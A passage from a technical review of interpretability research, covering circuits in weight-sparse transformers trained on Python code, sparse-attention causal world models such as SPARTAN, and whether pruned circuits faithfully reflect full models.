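A single attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant. Suppose the query is 4 and the key is 2 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. For the tokens `print`, `("` and `circuits`, the scores are 0, 8 and 0, and softmax gives the quote 99.9% of the attention. If the value at the quote is 1 for a double quote and $-1$ for a single quote, the head copies approximately that value to the last token. The final matrix turns a positive number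 into `")` and a negative one into `')`.

With these numbers, a long string causes little trouble. If 100 other tokens compete for attention, the quote still gets 97% of it.

The diagram shows all of the circuit's 12 nodes and 9 edges. By OpenAI's count, the circuit involves five entries of the residual stream, two neurons and two attention channels (one for the query and key, one for the value). Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way in the task.

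They also checked how well the description holds for ordinary code. Fixing the query at one value everywhere raised the pretraining loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Both increases are tiny, but the first is about 18% of the second, so the query probably varies in a useful way somewhere outside this task.

The entry that the head writes to is more impressive because it tracks whether the code is inside a string, and which kind, even at tokens where the model has no quotation mark to predict. Across ordinary code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. Gao and colleagues say they chose this node because it is so clean, and that other nodes are less clean.

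### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`, which is a single token. To do this, it has to represent the nesting depth.

The vector for `[` writes to three entries of the residual stream, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up, so the value is high at each opening bracket. The head with this channel has a query of almost zero and the same key at every token. All its attention scores are therefore nearly equal, and softmax spreads the attention evenly. The head ends up computing an average over everything so far. If the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, it writes

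$$d = \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

to one entry of the residual stream, which serves as the model's measure of depth.

A measure of depth is not yet a decision between `]` and `]]`. A second head, in layer 4, makes that decision with the help of an attention sink, a learned number $s$ that takes up attention when no token scores highly. If $q$ is the query and $k_j$ is the key at token $j$, the share of attention left for actual tokens is

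$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{q k_j}}$$

The query is the depth signal. With only one token to attend to and $s = 10$, an attention score of 5 gives that token 0.7% of the attention, and a score of 15 gives it 99.3%. A moderate difference in depth therefore switches the head from almost off to almost fully on. When the head is on, it raises the model's score for `]]`.

Anyone who understands this circuit can see how to break it, because $d$ is a proportion and not a count. Suppose the head switches on when $d$ is above 0.1, and take code that begins `values = [`, with each number and each comma as one token:

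| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | $d$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 5 numbers | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list, 5 numbers | 2 | 13 | 0.154 | `]]` (right) |
| Nested list, 10 numbers | 2 | 23 | 0.087 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list, 5 numbers, after a 6-token comment containing `[` | 2 | 18 | 0.111 | `]]` (wrong) |

The nested list fails from its ninth number onward. Moving the threshold only delays the failure, since a nested list of 10 numbers has nearly the same $d$ as a flat list of 5, and a long enough nested list will fall below any threshold.

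Gao and colleagues tried both attacks on the full, unpruned model. A comment reading "Don't get distracted:" followed by an opening bracket made the model close a flat list with `]]`. As a nested list grew to about 70 elements, the depth signal fell from above 0.25 to around 0.1, the probability of `]]` fell with it, and the model began to close the list with `]`.

Researchers used the structure of a circuit to predict mistakes on unusual inputs, and the whole model made those mistakes. This is the best evidence so far that people can read part of a weight-sparse model.

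Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. The dense models may not average brackets in the same way, though, since a model could misjudge depth in a long list for several reasons. A second hint that the two kinds of model work alike is that they tend to do badly at predicting the same tokens. The correlation is about as strong as between dense models that differ only in their random seed.

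Gao and colleagues simplified the published diagram to 7 nodes and 4 edges by removing some components that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. One of the removed components was attention layer 3, which amplifies the depth signal from layer 2. To check that it did nothing else to that signal, they replaced its output with a linear function of the layer 2 signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. So amplification accounts for most, but not all, of what layer 3 contributes here. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

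### Remembering a variable's type

The third task is closer to what people usually mean by keeping track of a situation. The code has either `current = set()` or `current = ""` near the top. Some lines later `current` appears again, and the model must follow it with `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

The later `current` can't get the type by attending to the earlier one, because a transformer's attention only goes backwards. When the model processes the first `current`, it has not yet reached `set()`, so nothing at that position can show the type. The type is available only at the `set()` token, which by itself doesn't show which variable it belongs to.

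The model seems to solve this with two heads. The first, in layer 4, attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token. The second, in layer 6, uses the name as both query and key, so the later `current` attends to the `set()` token that now carries the same name. This head then copies the type to the last token.

The name matters if, for example, a program also contains `label = ""`. The layer 4 head would attach `label` to the empty string and `current` to the set, so a later use of either name would match its own value.

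The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the other two. Gao and colleagues say only that they "believe" this is the algorithm, based on inspecting the connections, and they give a rough schematic instead of a full diagram. They also interpreted a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`. The circuit they describe should work for any name, but this version doesn't test that.

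### What the readable parts leave unread

A neuron that closes strings may also do other jobs, and its other connections give some idea of how many. Gao and colleagues therefore counted all the edges linking the interpreted parts of each circuit to the rest of the model. They also judged whether someone could have traced the circuit from its connections alone, without examples of the task.

| Circuit | Interpreted parts | Edges to the rest of the model | Traceable without task examples? |
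|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | May be difficult |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, so even in the cleanest example, most of the connections serve other purposes. For brackets, the components the researchers left out of their description (11 attention channels and 48 neurons) have another 1,217 edges.

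Only some nodes are monosemantic across all of the training data. In the more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in a dense model. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to a model, in which case more training won't remove it. Or the models may still be too narrow, since their residual streams have thousands of entries, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

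A label like "nesting depth" is also incomplete if the size of the activation matters. For example, the depth signal has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one list, and inside two nested lists. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which gives recent tokens more attention.

Gao and colleagues tested how often the size of a node's activation matters by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks. The results were noisy, but wider models with the same L0 tended to do better. Raising L0 at a fixed width also helped, although it makes circuits larger. The sparsest models therefore have the smallest circuits, but their nodes may be harder to describe as simply on or off.

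When Gao and colleagues announced the work on an AI alignment forum, they stressed that such a circuit holds for the whole task and is often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. The earlier account of a chess network's choice of move applied only to a single position. A commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably take more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation in even these small models remain uninterpreted. The interpreted parts are also in dispute, because a replication titled *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the pruned circuits misrepresent what the full model does.

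### Is this a world model?

For these models, the world is a Python program, and each circuit tracks one piece of the program's state: which quotation mark is open, how deep the brackets go, or what type a variable has. The ablations and bracket attacks show that the models use these facts in their predictions. So the circuits contain fragments of a world model, though their quality is uneven.

The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude anything that an equally simple map could compute directly from the input. Bracket depth does poorly on this test because true depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, is a linear function of token counts. The model's version is even simpler. The circuit as described does not subtract closing brackets, so what the researchers call nesting depth is closer to the density of opening brackets. That density was presumably a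 good enough substitute for depth on the lists in the training data, much as the Manhattan network's directions were fine until some streets were closed.

Detecting an open quotation mark is not much harder, because this vocabulary has different tokens for opening and closing quotes, so counting them would often be enough.

The variable's type is a better candidate. If a program has several variables, counting tokens can't determine which one is the set. The model has to connect a name with a type, store that link and retrieve the type later. The two-head circuit would do this, but it is the circuit with the weakest evidence.

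None of the three includes many rules. Othello-GPT's representation of the board changes with every move, sometimes on squares far from the new disc, whereas a variable in the type task gets its type once and keeps it. A real model of a running program would have to update its state as lines execute, which the 20 tasks hardly test.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have trained a weight-sparse transformer and a dense one on the same game or simulated world and compared how easily people can read the state from each. This is the natural next experiment and the central gap in the evidence, because researchers can check what a readable circuit has missed only when the world is known. In a model trained on Python code, they can find a circuit for closing strings but can't tell how much of the program's state the model represents elsewhere.

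Existing comparisons of sparse and dense models mostly use text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares them weight by weight on code and simple stories. Korznikov and colleagues also used stories, in an unusually well-controlled comparison, but they studied sparse activations. Their main model allows 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for dense models with the same loss, 67% for dense models with the same width, and 50% for guessing. This directly tests whether a label predicts a neuron's behaviour. But a children's story has no official list of facts, so we can't tell from a high score whether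 the neurons cover the state of the story or only the parts that are easy to name.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) is the closest study with sparse weights. Sheng and Fu trained the same 8-layer transformer on small logic problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its weights held at zero. Each problem lists known facts and a goal, such as proving "$p$ and $q$" from $p$ and $q$, and the model predicts the next step.

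Sheng and Fu then asked whether the dense model and the 75% sparse one used the same circuits. When they compared the ten most important groups of connections in each, the overlap was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what chance would give. The overlap between attention heads was 0.03 with tied scores broken at random. An earlier figure of 0.67 was inflated because many heads had tied scores and the program broke the ties by the order in which it listed the heads. In an example they traced in both models, the information followed the same broad path through different components.

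This is relevant to the bracket result because it shows how two models can share a method, and perhaps its weaknesses, without sharing recognisable parts. It doesn't show which model is easier to read, because Sheng and Fu compared circuits and did not test whether a person could recover the proof state from either model. The proof state would also be a poor test of readability here, since the input spells it out in full. Their sparsest models keep one weight in ten, whereas the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues keep about one in a thousand.

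*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulated worlds but studies a different kind of sparsity. It trained models that turn each camera image into a vector and predict how an action will change it, and compared dense vectors with vectors in which many entries are exactly zero. In one environment, a moving dot obeys different rules in different zones. The pattern of zero and nonzero entries identified the zone as accurately as the full vector did, while the sizes of the entries were a better guide to the dot's position. The pattern changed at the zone boundaries even when the images didn't show them. This format is attractive for human readers because the pattern indicates which rules apply and the sizes indicate where things are.

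However, Kuang and colleagues' direct comparison of sparse and dense models is mainly about planning. Sparse vectors improved success on a block-pushing task by up to 57% with a medium-sized predictor, but made little difference with a large one. The active entries also didn't always track what a person would want to know. In a task where a robot handles a cube, the pattern of active entries changed mostly with the movement of the robot's arm (a correlation of 0.87) and much less with the cube's (0.26). The researchers had to add another training term, which makes the pattern change more slowly, to get correlations of 0.40 for the arm and 0.80 for the cube.

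Researchers have already trained weight-sparse models large enough for the missing experiment, which is to train one on Othello. Gao and colleagues' models have up to hundreds of millions of weights in total, and the copy of Othello-GPT that Cao and colleagues studied has 25.3 million parameters. The experiment could show whether a weight-sparse network gives "D5 is mine" its own entry in the residual stream or still represents it as a direction spread across hundreds of entries. Researchers could also trace how a move at one end of a line changes the disc at the other, which they have only partly done in the dense network.

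The result is hard to predict. A dense network can be quite readable. The one that Kniazev and Fijalkow trained on Sudoku, for example, has neurons that each detect when a particular cell has only one digit left. Othello might also be difficult for a sparse network, because whether a disc flips can depend on every square along a line, and a neuron with few connections can't combine information from many squares. The network would have to build the answer from intermediate results, which might make each neuron easier to read but the circuit longer.

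## Can sparse attention yield an explicit causal model of an environment?

In small simulated worlds, sparse attention has produced nearly correct, explicit causal diagrams, but only if researchers separate the objects first. The clearest case is SPARTAN, the transformer that switches each link between objects on or off. At every time step, it produces a diagram of which objects influence which. In two simulated environments, its diagrams differed from the true ones by one to two arrows on average. Another group rebuilt the method without the original code and got much worse diagrams from a transformer, but similar ones from a different type of network.

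The simulators supply the true causal graph, so researchers can check every arrow. SPARTAN's weights are dense, and only the links between objects are sparse.

### Global and local causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In a physical scene, the causes are the objects' current states, and the effects are their states one time step later.

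Over a whole game of billiards, any ball can hit any other. A single graph for the whole game therefore needs arrows in both directions between every pair of balls, or 90 arrows for ten balls. Lei and colleagues argue that global graphs like this are often close to fully connected, so they contain very little useful information.

A local causal graph describes one moment, with arrows only for the influences that matter near the current state. While two balls are far apart, nudging one would not change where the other is a moment later, so there is no arrow between them. Just before they collide, each ball's next state depends on the other's position and velocity, so the graph has an arrow in each direction. These arrows disappear after the collision, so the sequence of graphs is enough to tell when the balls hit each other.

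Local graphs also suit scenes where the number of objects varies. In traffic, a global graph would have to connect every pair of vehicles, whereas a local one might contain a single arrow from a braking car to the car behind it.

### How SPARTAN chooses its links

SPARTAN uses one token per object. In the simulated environments, masks supplied with the data cut each object out of the image, and a separate network compresses each cutout into a vector of 32 or 64 numbers. The image of a moving ball also shows where it was a moment earlier, so the vector can include its velocity.

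The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, as an ordinary transformer does. It then draws a yes-or-no link at random for each pair of objects:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the dot product is 4, object $i$ receives information from object $j$ with a probability of 98.2%. If it is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is $-4$, only 1.8%. The model multiplies the ordinary attention weight by $A_{ij}$, so a link that is off passes on none of $j$'s value:

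$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The queries and keys depend on the current state, so the links change as the objects move. A random yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation instead.

### Counting indirect influence

With several layers, one object can influence another even if no layer links them directly. Suppose a scene contains a cue ball, a red ball and a blue ball. In layer 1, the red ball's token receives information from the cue ball's. In layer 2, the blue ball's token receives information from the red ball's, including some that came from the cue ball's.

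SPARTAN keeps track of this with a path matrix:

$$\bar{A} = (A^L + I) \cdots (A^2 + I)(A^1 + I)$$

The superscripts number the layers. The identity matrix $I$ is there because each token also keeps its own residual stream from layer to layer. In the example, row $i$ shows what object $i$ receives:

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

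The 1 at the bottom left represents the indirect path from the cue ball to the blue ball. If the two links came in the opposite order, that entry would be 0, because the blue ball's token would copy from the red ball's token before the cue ball's information had reached the red ball's token.

Each entry of $\bar{A}$ counts the paths from one object to another, and the local causal graph has an arrow wherever the count is at least 1. If layer 2 also linked the cue ball to the red ball, the entry for that pair would rise from 1 to 2. The graph would stay the same, but the sum of the entries would rise from 6 to 7. Training penalizes this sum, so it discourages redundant links as well as false ones.

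### Pruning without losing accuracy

A fixed penalty on paths is hard to set, since one that is too large makes the model drop all its links. Lei and colleagues instead look for the fewest paths that still allow accurate predictions. They first train a fully connected model and use its loss as a target, $\tau$. They then solve

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,|\bar{A}| + \lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] - \tau\bigr)$$

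where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|\bar{A}|$ is the sum of the path counts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts high, so at first training is almost entirely about prediction. It grows further while the loss is above the target and shrinks once the loss is below it, which lets the path penalty take over. The number of active links therefore rises early in training and then falls. The weight-sparse Python models lost their weights on a timetable set in advance, whereas here the prediction error sets the pace.

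### Pong, a physics simulator and real traffic

Lei and colleagues tested three-layer models on two simulated environments. Interventional Pong is a version of the video game with four objects: a ball, two paddles that follow it, and the score. CREATE is a two-dimensional physics simulator with balls, walls, ladders that the balls climb, and cannons that fire them. A third test used recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset. In this test, the model predicts one vehicle's path from about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines.

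The diagrams were scored by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows by which a learned diagram differs from the true one. If the true diagram has arrows from the ball to both paddles, and the learned one has arrows from the ball to the left paddle and from the score to the ball, the SHD is 2 because one arrow is missing and one is false.

| | Pong: error | Pong: SHD | CREATE: error | CREATE: SHD | Traffic: error | Traffic: SHD |
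|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

The errors are in different units in each environment. SPARTAN produced better diagrams than the ordinary transformer and predicted about as accurately. It took longer to train in the traffic environment, up to two weeks on four GPUs, while the ordinary transformer took less than one week.

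Lei and colleagues derived a diagram from the ordinary transformer by counting a link wherever its attention exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest SHD, which favours the transformer because this choice requires knowing the true graph. The resulting diagrams still had false arrows, such as one from the score to the ball.

The comparison doesn't include a blank diagram, one with no arrows, as a baseline. In Pong, the ball always influences both paddles, while other arrows between objects appear only when the ball bounces off a paddle or someone scores. A blank diagram should therefore be wrong by two or three arrows on most time steps, much closer to SPARTAN's 1.51 than to the transformer's 6.37. In CREATE, where arrows appear only when objects interact, it might be wrong by even fewer. The transformer's 6.37 at the best threshold is also odd, because a high enough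 threshold would erase every link and give the same score as a blank diagram. Perhaps the search did not go that high, or the true graphs have more arrows than the published description suggests.

The traffic results are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true graph. Lei and colleagues compared the diagrams with people's judgements of which vehicles mattered to the driver, and they describe these judgements as subjective. SPARTAN mostly attended to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and people mostly chose those vehicles too. Linking each vehicle to its nearest neighbours would not give the same result, since a car far ahead can matter while a nearby one going the other way does not.

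### Removing irrelevant objects

If a model depends only on true causes, removing anything else from the scene should leave its predictions alone. Lei and colleagues took each object in turn, removed everything that did not influence it according to the true graph or the human labels, and measured how much the prediction error changed:

| | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
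| Pong | 24.5% | 1,140.2% | 22.2% (one fixed graph) |
| CREATE | 28.6% | 138.2% | 73.6% (one fixed graph) |
| Traffic | 13.9% | 32.8% | 25.5% (attention to nearest neighbours only) |

This is better evidence than the SHD scores because it tests what the predictions depend on and needs no threshold. In Pong, the ordinary transformer's error increased about twelvefold on average, so the model had relied heavily on irrelevant objects even though it predicted well when they were present. Earlier tests of other architectures on the same traffic task found changes of 25% to 38%, and 22% for one trained on specially altered scenes.

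The fixed-graph model did as well as SPARTAN in Pong, where the true graph hardly changes. In CREATE, it had a worse SHD than the ordinary transformer (8.77 against 6.29) but was much less sensitive to irrelevant objects, so a more accurate graph doesn't always mean a more robust model.

SPARTAN's own changes of 14% to 29% are not negligible. False links must explain some of this. The attention formula may also contribute, because its denominator includes objects whose links are off, so removing one can rescale what an object receives from the others. The test used the true graph or human labels to decide what to remove, not SPARTAN's diagram, so it shows that the model mostly ignores irrelevant objects but does not measure how reliably a person could predict the model's behaviour from the diagram it gives at a particular moment.

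### Adapting to new rules

Lei and colleagues also wanted a model that could adapt quickly when the rules change. They relied on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that most natural changes in an environment alter only a few of its causal mechanisms. For example, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road has to change lane position, but can still stop at red lights and keep a safe distance.

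The training data came from several versions of each environment. In Pong, these included one in which the ball curves, one with friction in the middle of the field, and one in which the left paddle moves away from the ball. Each sequence is labeled with its version, but not with which object behaves differently. SPARTAN learns a vector for each version and adds it to the scene as an extra token. The path penalty also applies to this token. If the token's only path leads to the left paddle, a person can see from the diagram that the new rule affects only that paddle.

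To adapt to an unlabelled environment, SPARTAN keeps its weights fixed and searches for the token that best fits five observed trajectories. In versions of an environment it had trained on, its error was often as low as when it was given the correct token. In new versions, such as Pong with both a curving ball and a left paddle that moves away, or CREATE with three ladders instead of one, it had the lowest error of the models tested.

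It's unclear how much of this advantage comes from sparsity. The ordinary transformer adapted by updating its weights on the same five trajectories, which is much harder with so little data than fitting one vector. A dense transformer that also searched for a token would have been a fairer comparison. The fixed-graph model searched for a token and did worse, but it was a weaker predictor to begin with. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the token search may fail on wholly new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, and that a model with enough data could learn such behaviour by updating its weights.

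### Rebuilding SPARTAN without its code

Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025), in *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, applied the same path penalty to a state-space model, a network that processes a sequence by repeatedly updating a fixed-size memory. Their model predicts how each object would move on its own, then uses attention layers to add the interactions. They trained it on Interventional Pong, rebuilt the sparse transformer for comparison, and removed the penalty from both:

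| | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁴) | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model, with penalty | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| State-space model, no penalty | 3.46 | 16.40 |
| Transformer, with penalty | 5.27 | 11.15 |
| Transformer, no penalty | 5.34 | 16.81 |

Without the penalty, prediction got only slightly worse, but the diagrams became useless because they linked every pair of objects. Good predictions are therefore not evidence of a good diagram. This is partly expected, because ordinary training doesn't push a model to switch off links it doesn't need. An SHD of 16 means the links are uninformative, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model relies on all of them.

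The state-space model's SHD of 1.41 is good independent evidence for the penalty. The rebuilt transformer does not provide the same support, since its SHD of 11.15 is far above the 1.51 that Lei and colleagues reported. Petri and colleagues had no original code to check against and attributed the gap to implementation differences. Their scenes also count the border of the field as an object, which allows more wrong arrows. In their published formula, each link is the number $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ itself, not a random yes or no with that probability, so a link can weaken without ever closing. They also trained the network that compresses the objects at the same time as the world model.

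Another possible cause appears in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, a later paper from the Oxford laboratory behind SPARTAN. Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain that while a model is first learning to predict, its attention scores can become so extreme that their gradients almost disappear, so the model can hardly reorganise its links when the path penalty takes over. They added a small penalty on extreme scores and found that the method needed it. If the rebuilt transformer got stuck in this way, its failure would show that the method is delicate, not that the original result was wrong. Until someone reproduces the original scores, though, the evidence that a transformer can produce such accurate diagrams in Pong comes from one group.

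Two other studies also found that sparse models predicted better than dense ones. Ebersberger (2025), in *Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization*, penalized attention in a transformer that predicts a simple grid world. The penalized model was more accurate than an ordinary transformer and varied less between training runs, particularly when data were scarce. *Modeling What Changes* (2026) reports on longer predictions in scenes where a robot moves objects. After 20 steps, a sparse model that copies unchanged objects forward was 3.4 to 6.4 times as accurate as a dense one. But it was worse than predicting that nothing would move, with an error of 0.373 against 0.277 for three objects. Its advantage over the dense model came mostly from objects that stayed still.

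### When the sparsest model is the right one

Lei and colleagues do not prove that the sparsest accurate graph is the true one, and it may not be, even in Pong. Both paddles follow the ball, so the left paddle's position indicates the ball's fairly well. A model could therefore predict the right paddle from the left one instead of the ball, using the same number of arrows as the true graph, and the sparsity penalty would not favour either graph. Only small differences in accuracy, or versions of the game in which one paddle behaves differently, would reveal the mistake. When Lei and colleagues published the work at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, they replaced "Learning Local Causation" in the title with "Attending to What Matters".

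Baumgartner and colleagues prove a result about a related problem, recovering hidden properties such as mass from how objects move. In their set-up, an encoder turns an observed trajectory into a few numbers, which SPARTAN uses to predict the motion. They ask when each number will correspond to one physical property.

Sparsity helps keep properties separate because mixing two of them usually takes more links. Suppose parameter $\theta_1$ affects only object 1 and $\theta_2$ affects only object 2. A model could instead store half their sum and half their difference, so that values of 2 and 4 become 3 and $-1$. It could still predict everything, but it would need four links instead of two because each object would depend on both numbers. A model limited to two links therefore has to store the parameters separately.

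Their theorem guarantees this separation, up to the order and scale of the numbers, if every parameter $i$ satisfies

$$\bigcap_{a \in \mathrm{Ch}(i)} \mathrm{Pa}(a) = \{i\}$$

where $\mathrm{Ch}(i)$ is the set of variables that parameter $i$ influences and $\mathrm{Pa}(a)$ is the set of parameters that influence variable $a$. In words, no other parameter may influence everything that parameter $i$ does.

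The masses of three colliding balls fail this test on a global graph, because each mass can affect all three balls. Local graphs can distinguish the masses. When balls 1 and 2 collide, the masses that affect both of them are $\{1, 2\}$. When balls 1 and 3 collide, they are $\{1, 3\}$. Only mass 1 is in both sets, so the two collisions together single it out, although neither could alone. With only two balls, the set is always $\{1, 2\}$ and the theorem guarantees nothing.

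The guarantee applies only if the model reproduces the trajectories exactly, uses no more links than the true system, and has the right number of parameters from the start. Training can only approximate the first two conditions. The theorem also assumes that motion changes smoothly with the parameters, which is not true of sudden collisions. It concerns hidden parameters, so it doesn't establish that SPARTAN's arrows between objects are correct.

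Baumgartner and colleagues tested the method eight times on each of four simulated systems. SPARTAN consistently separated the parameters in all four. A model with one global graph separated them in the two systems that satisfy the global condition but failed completely on five colliding balls, as the theory would suggest. An ordinary transformer also did well on the colliding balls, perhaps because softmax attention already favours a few links in simple cases. All the models predicted about equally well, so here too it was impossible to tell from prediction error which ones had a readable structure.

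In one system, friction slows two particles and a spring pulls one of them towards the centre. Raising one number in the SPARTAN model weakened the spring and left the other particle's path unchanged. In a dense network without attention, changing any number altered the whole scene in ways that were hard to interpret. The SPARTAN number is readable in the sense used here, because a person can say what it represents and predict what changing it will do.

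### Are real environments sparse enough?

All this depends on the environment having few interactions at any one time. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked this in eight simulated robot tasks by computing how a tiny change in each variable, such as a joint's angle or speed, would affect every variable one step later. They collected a million steps per task and counted the effects that were always zero. Half the tasks had no such effects. In the other half, only 5% to 19% of the possible effects of one state variable on another were always zero. In every task, the robots' actions affected every variable at some point.

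Local sparsity was more common. For example, when a robot finger flicked a spinning object, more of the effects were zero while the two were apart than while they were touching. These patterns usually lasted several steps before switching. This supports using local graphs, but also shows that the right amount of sparsity varies by task. Pandaram and colleagues warn that too strong a preference for sparsity could block important interactions.

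They also trained small dense networks to predict the next state and found them far less sparse than the real dynamics. A general sparsity penalty made the networks sparser but their predictions worse. Penalizing only the effects known to be zero made the networks sparser without making predictions worse, but this requires knowing beforehand which effects are zero.

These results concern individual variables, while SPARTAN models whole objects, so they don't transfer directly. The joints of one robot are physically connected, so nearly every joint affects every other, while separate balls or cars may interact only occasionally. A diagram of separate objects may therefore be very informative even if a diagram of one robot's joints would not be.

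### What the diagram leaves out

A local causal graph shows that one ball is affecting another, but not how. The collision rule is in SPARTAN's dense weights, which nobody has explained. A person could use the graph to predict that moving a distant ball will have no effect, but not which way a struck ball will roll. Under the earlier definition of a world model, the graph makes part of the rules readable, namely what depends on what.

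SPARTAN also receives its objects already separated. In the simulations, the masks separate them, and in the traffic data, each vehicle has its own recorded path. The network therefore has little opportunity to mix two objects in one token, as the Othello network mixes squares in its residual stream. Researchers have also sparsified attention in pretrained language models, but an attention link in those models connects pieces of text, which may not correspond to separate things in the world.

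In *Causal Process Models*, Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) try to learn the objects and the links together. One part of their model extracts objects from images without masks. Other parts, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), choose at each step which two objects a force involves and which of them it affects. The model predicted physical scenes better than densely connected models did, especially over longer periods and when the number of objects varied. Its diagrams are easy to read partly because Orujlu and colleagues built in the rules that a force always involves exactly two objects and can affect only those two.

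Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, encourage a model to learn interactions between objects without penalizing its links. They hide most of an object's recent history during training, so the model has to infer what happened to it from the other objects. A separate pretrained network finds the objects in the video. When they hid four of the seven object slots, accuracy on questions about what would have happened in a different situation rose from 47.7% to 68.8%. However, the method provides only soft attention weights, not a diagram in which each link is either present or absent, and Nam and colleagues state that calling the model "causal" does not mean it has identified the true causes.

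## Do the small circuits describe what the model really does?

Small circuits don't always describe what the model really does. In a replication on small language models, the search often found a small circuit that gave the right answers in a different way from the full model. The circuits published for Python code have better support, especially the one for counting brackets, but even they don't fully meet the strictest standard researchers have proposed.

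A circuit is faithful if it gives the same answers as the full model and uses the same mechanism to reach them. An unfaithful circuit may show readers a mechanism that the model doesn't use, leading them to make wrong predictions about what the model does on new inputs.

### How a search can create a mechanism

The pruning algorithm switches off as many nodes as it can while the rest still do the task. It judges a circuit by its answers and its size, so it can exploit nodes that cancel each other out in the full model. Suppose four nodes affect whether the next word is "when" or "is", and a positive total favours "when":

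| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a female name | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After a male name | −3 | +3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The full model favors neither of the two words. If the search keeps only node A, the total is +3 after a female name and −3 after a male one, so the circuit chooses the word by gender. Node A does respond to gender, but the full model never uses gender to make this choice. A model with 1,000 nodes has $2^{1000}$ possible circuits, which gives the search many chances to find a combination like this.

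### A replication on simple stories

Jacob Drori tested for this problem in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published in February 2026 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the others kept 1 weight in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500.

The models had three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. These results mostly support the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, although Drori counted nodes instead of edges and the models had different numbers of nonzero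 weights. The circuits also looked readable.

Drori then changed the first task so that the right answer made no sense. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the target word was "when", and after the same sentence about Leo it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still very few. (The published string circuit has 12.)

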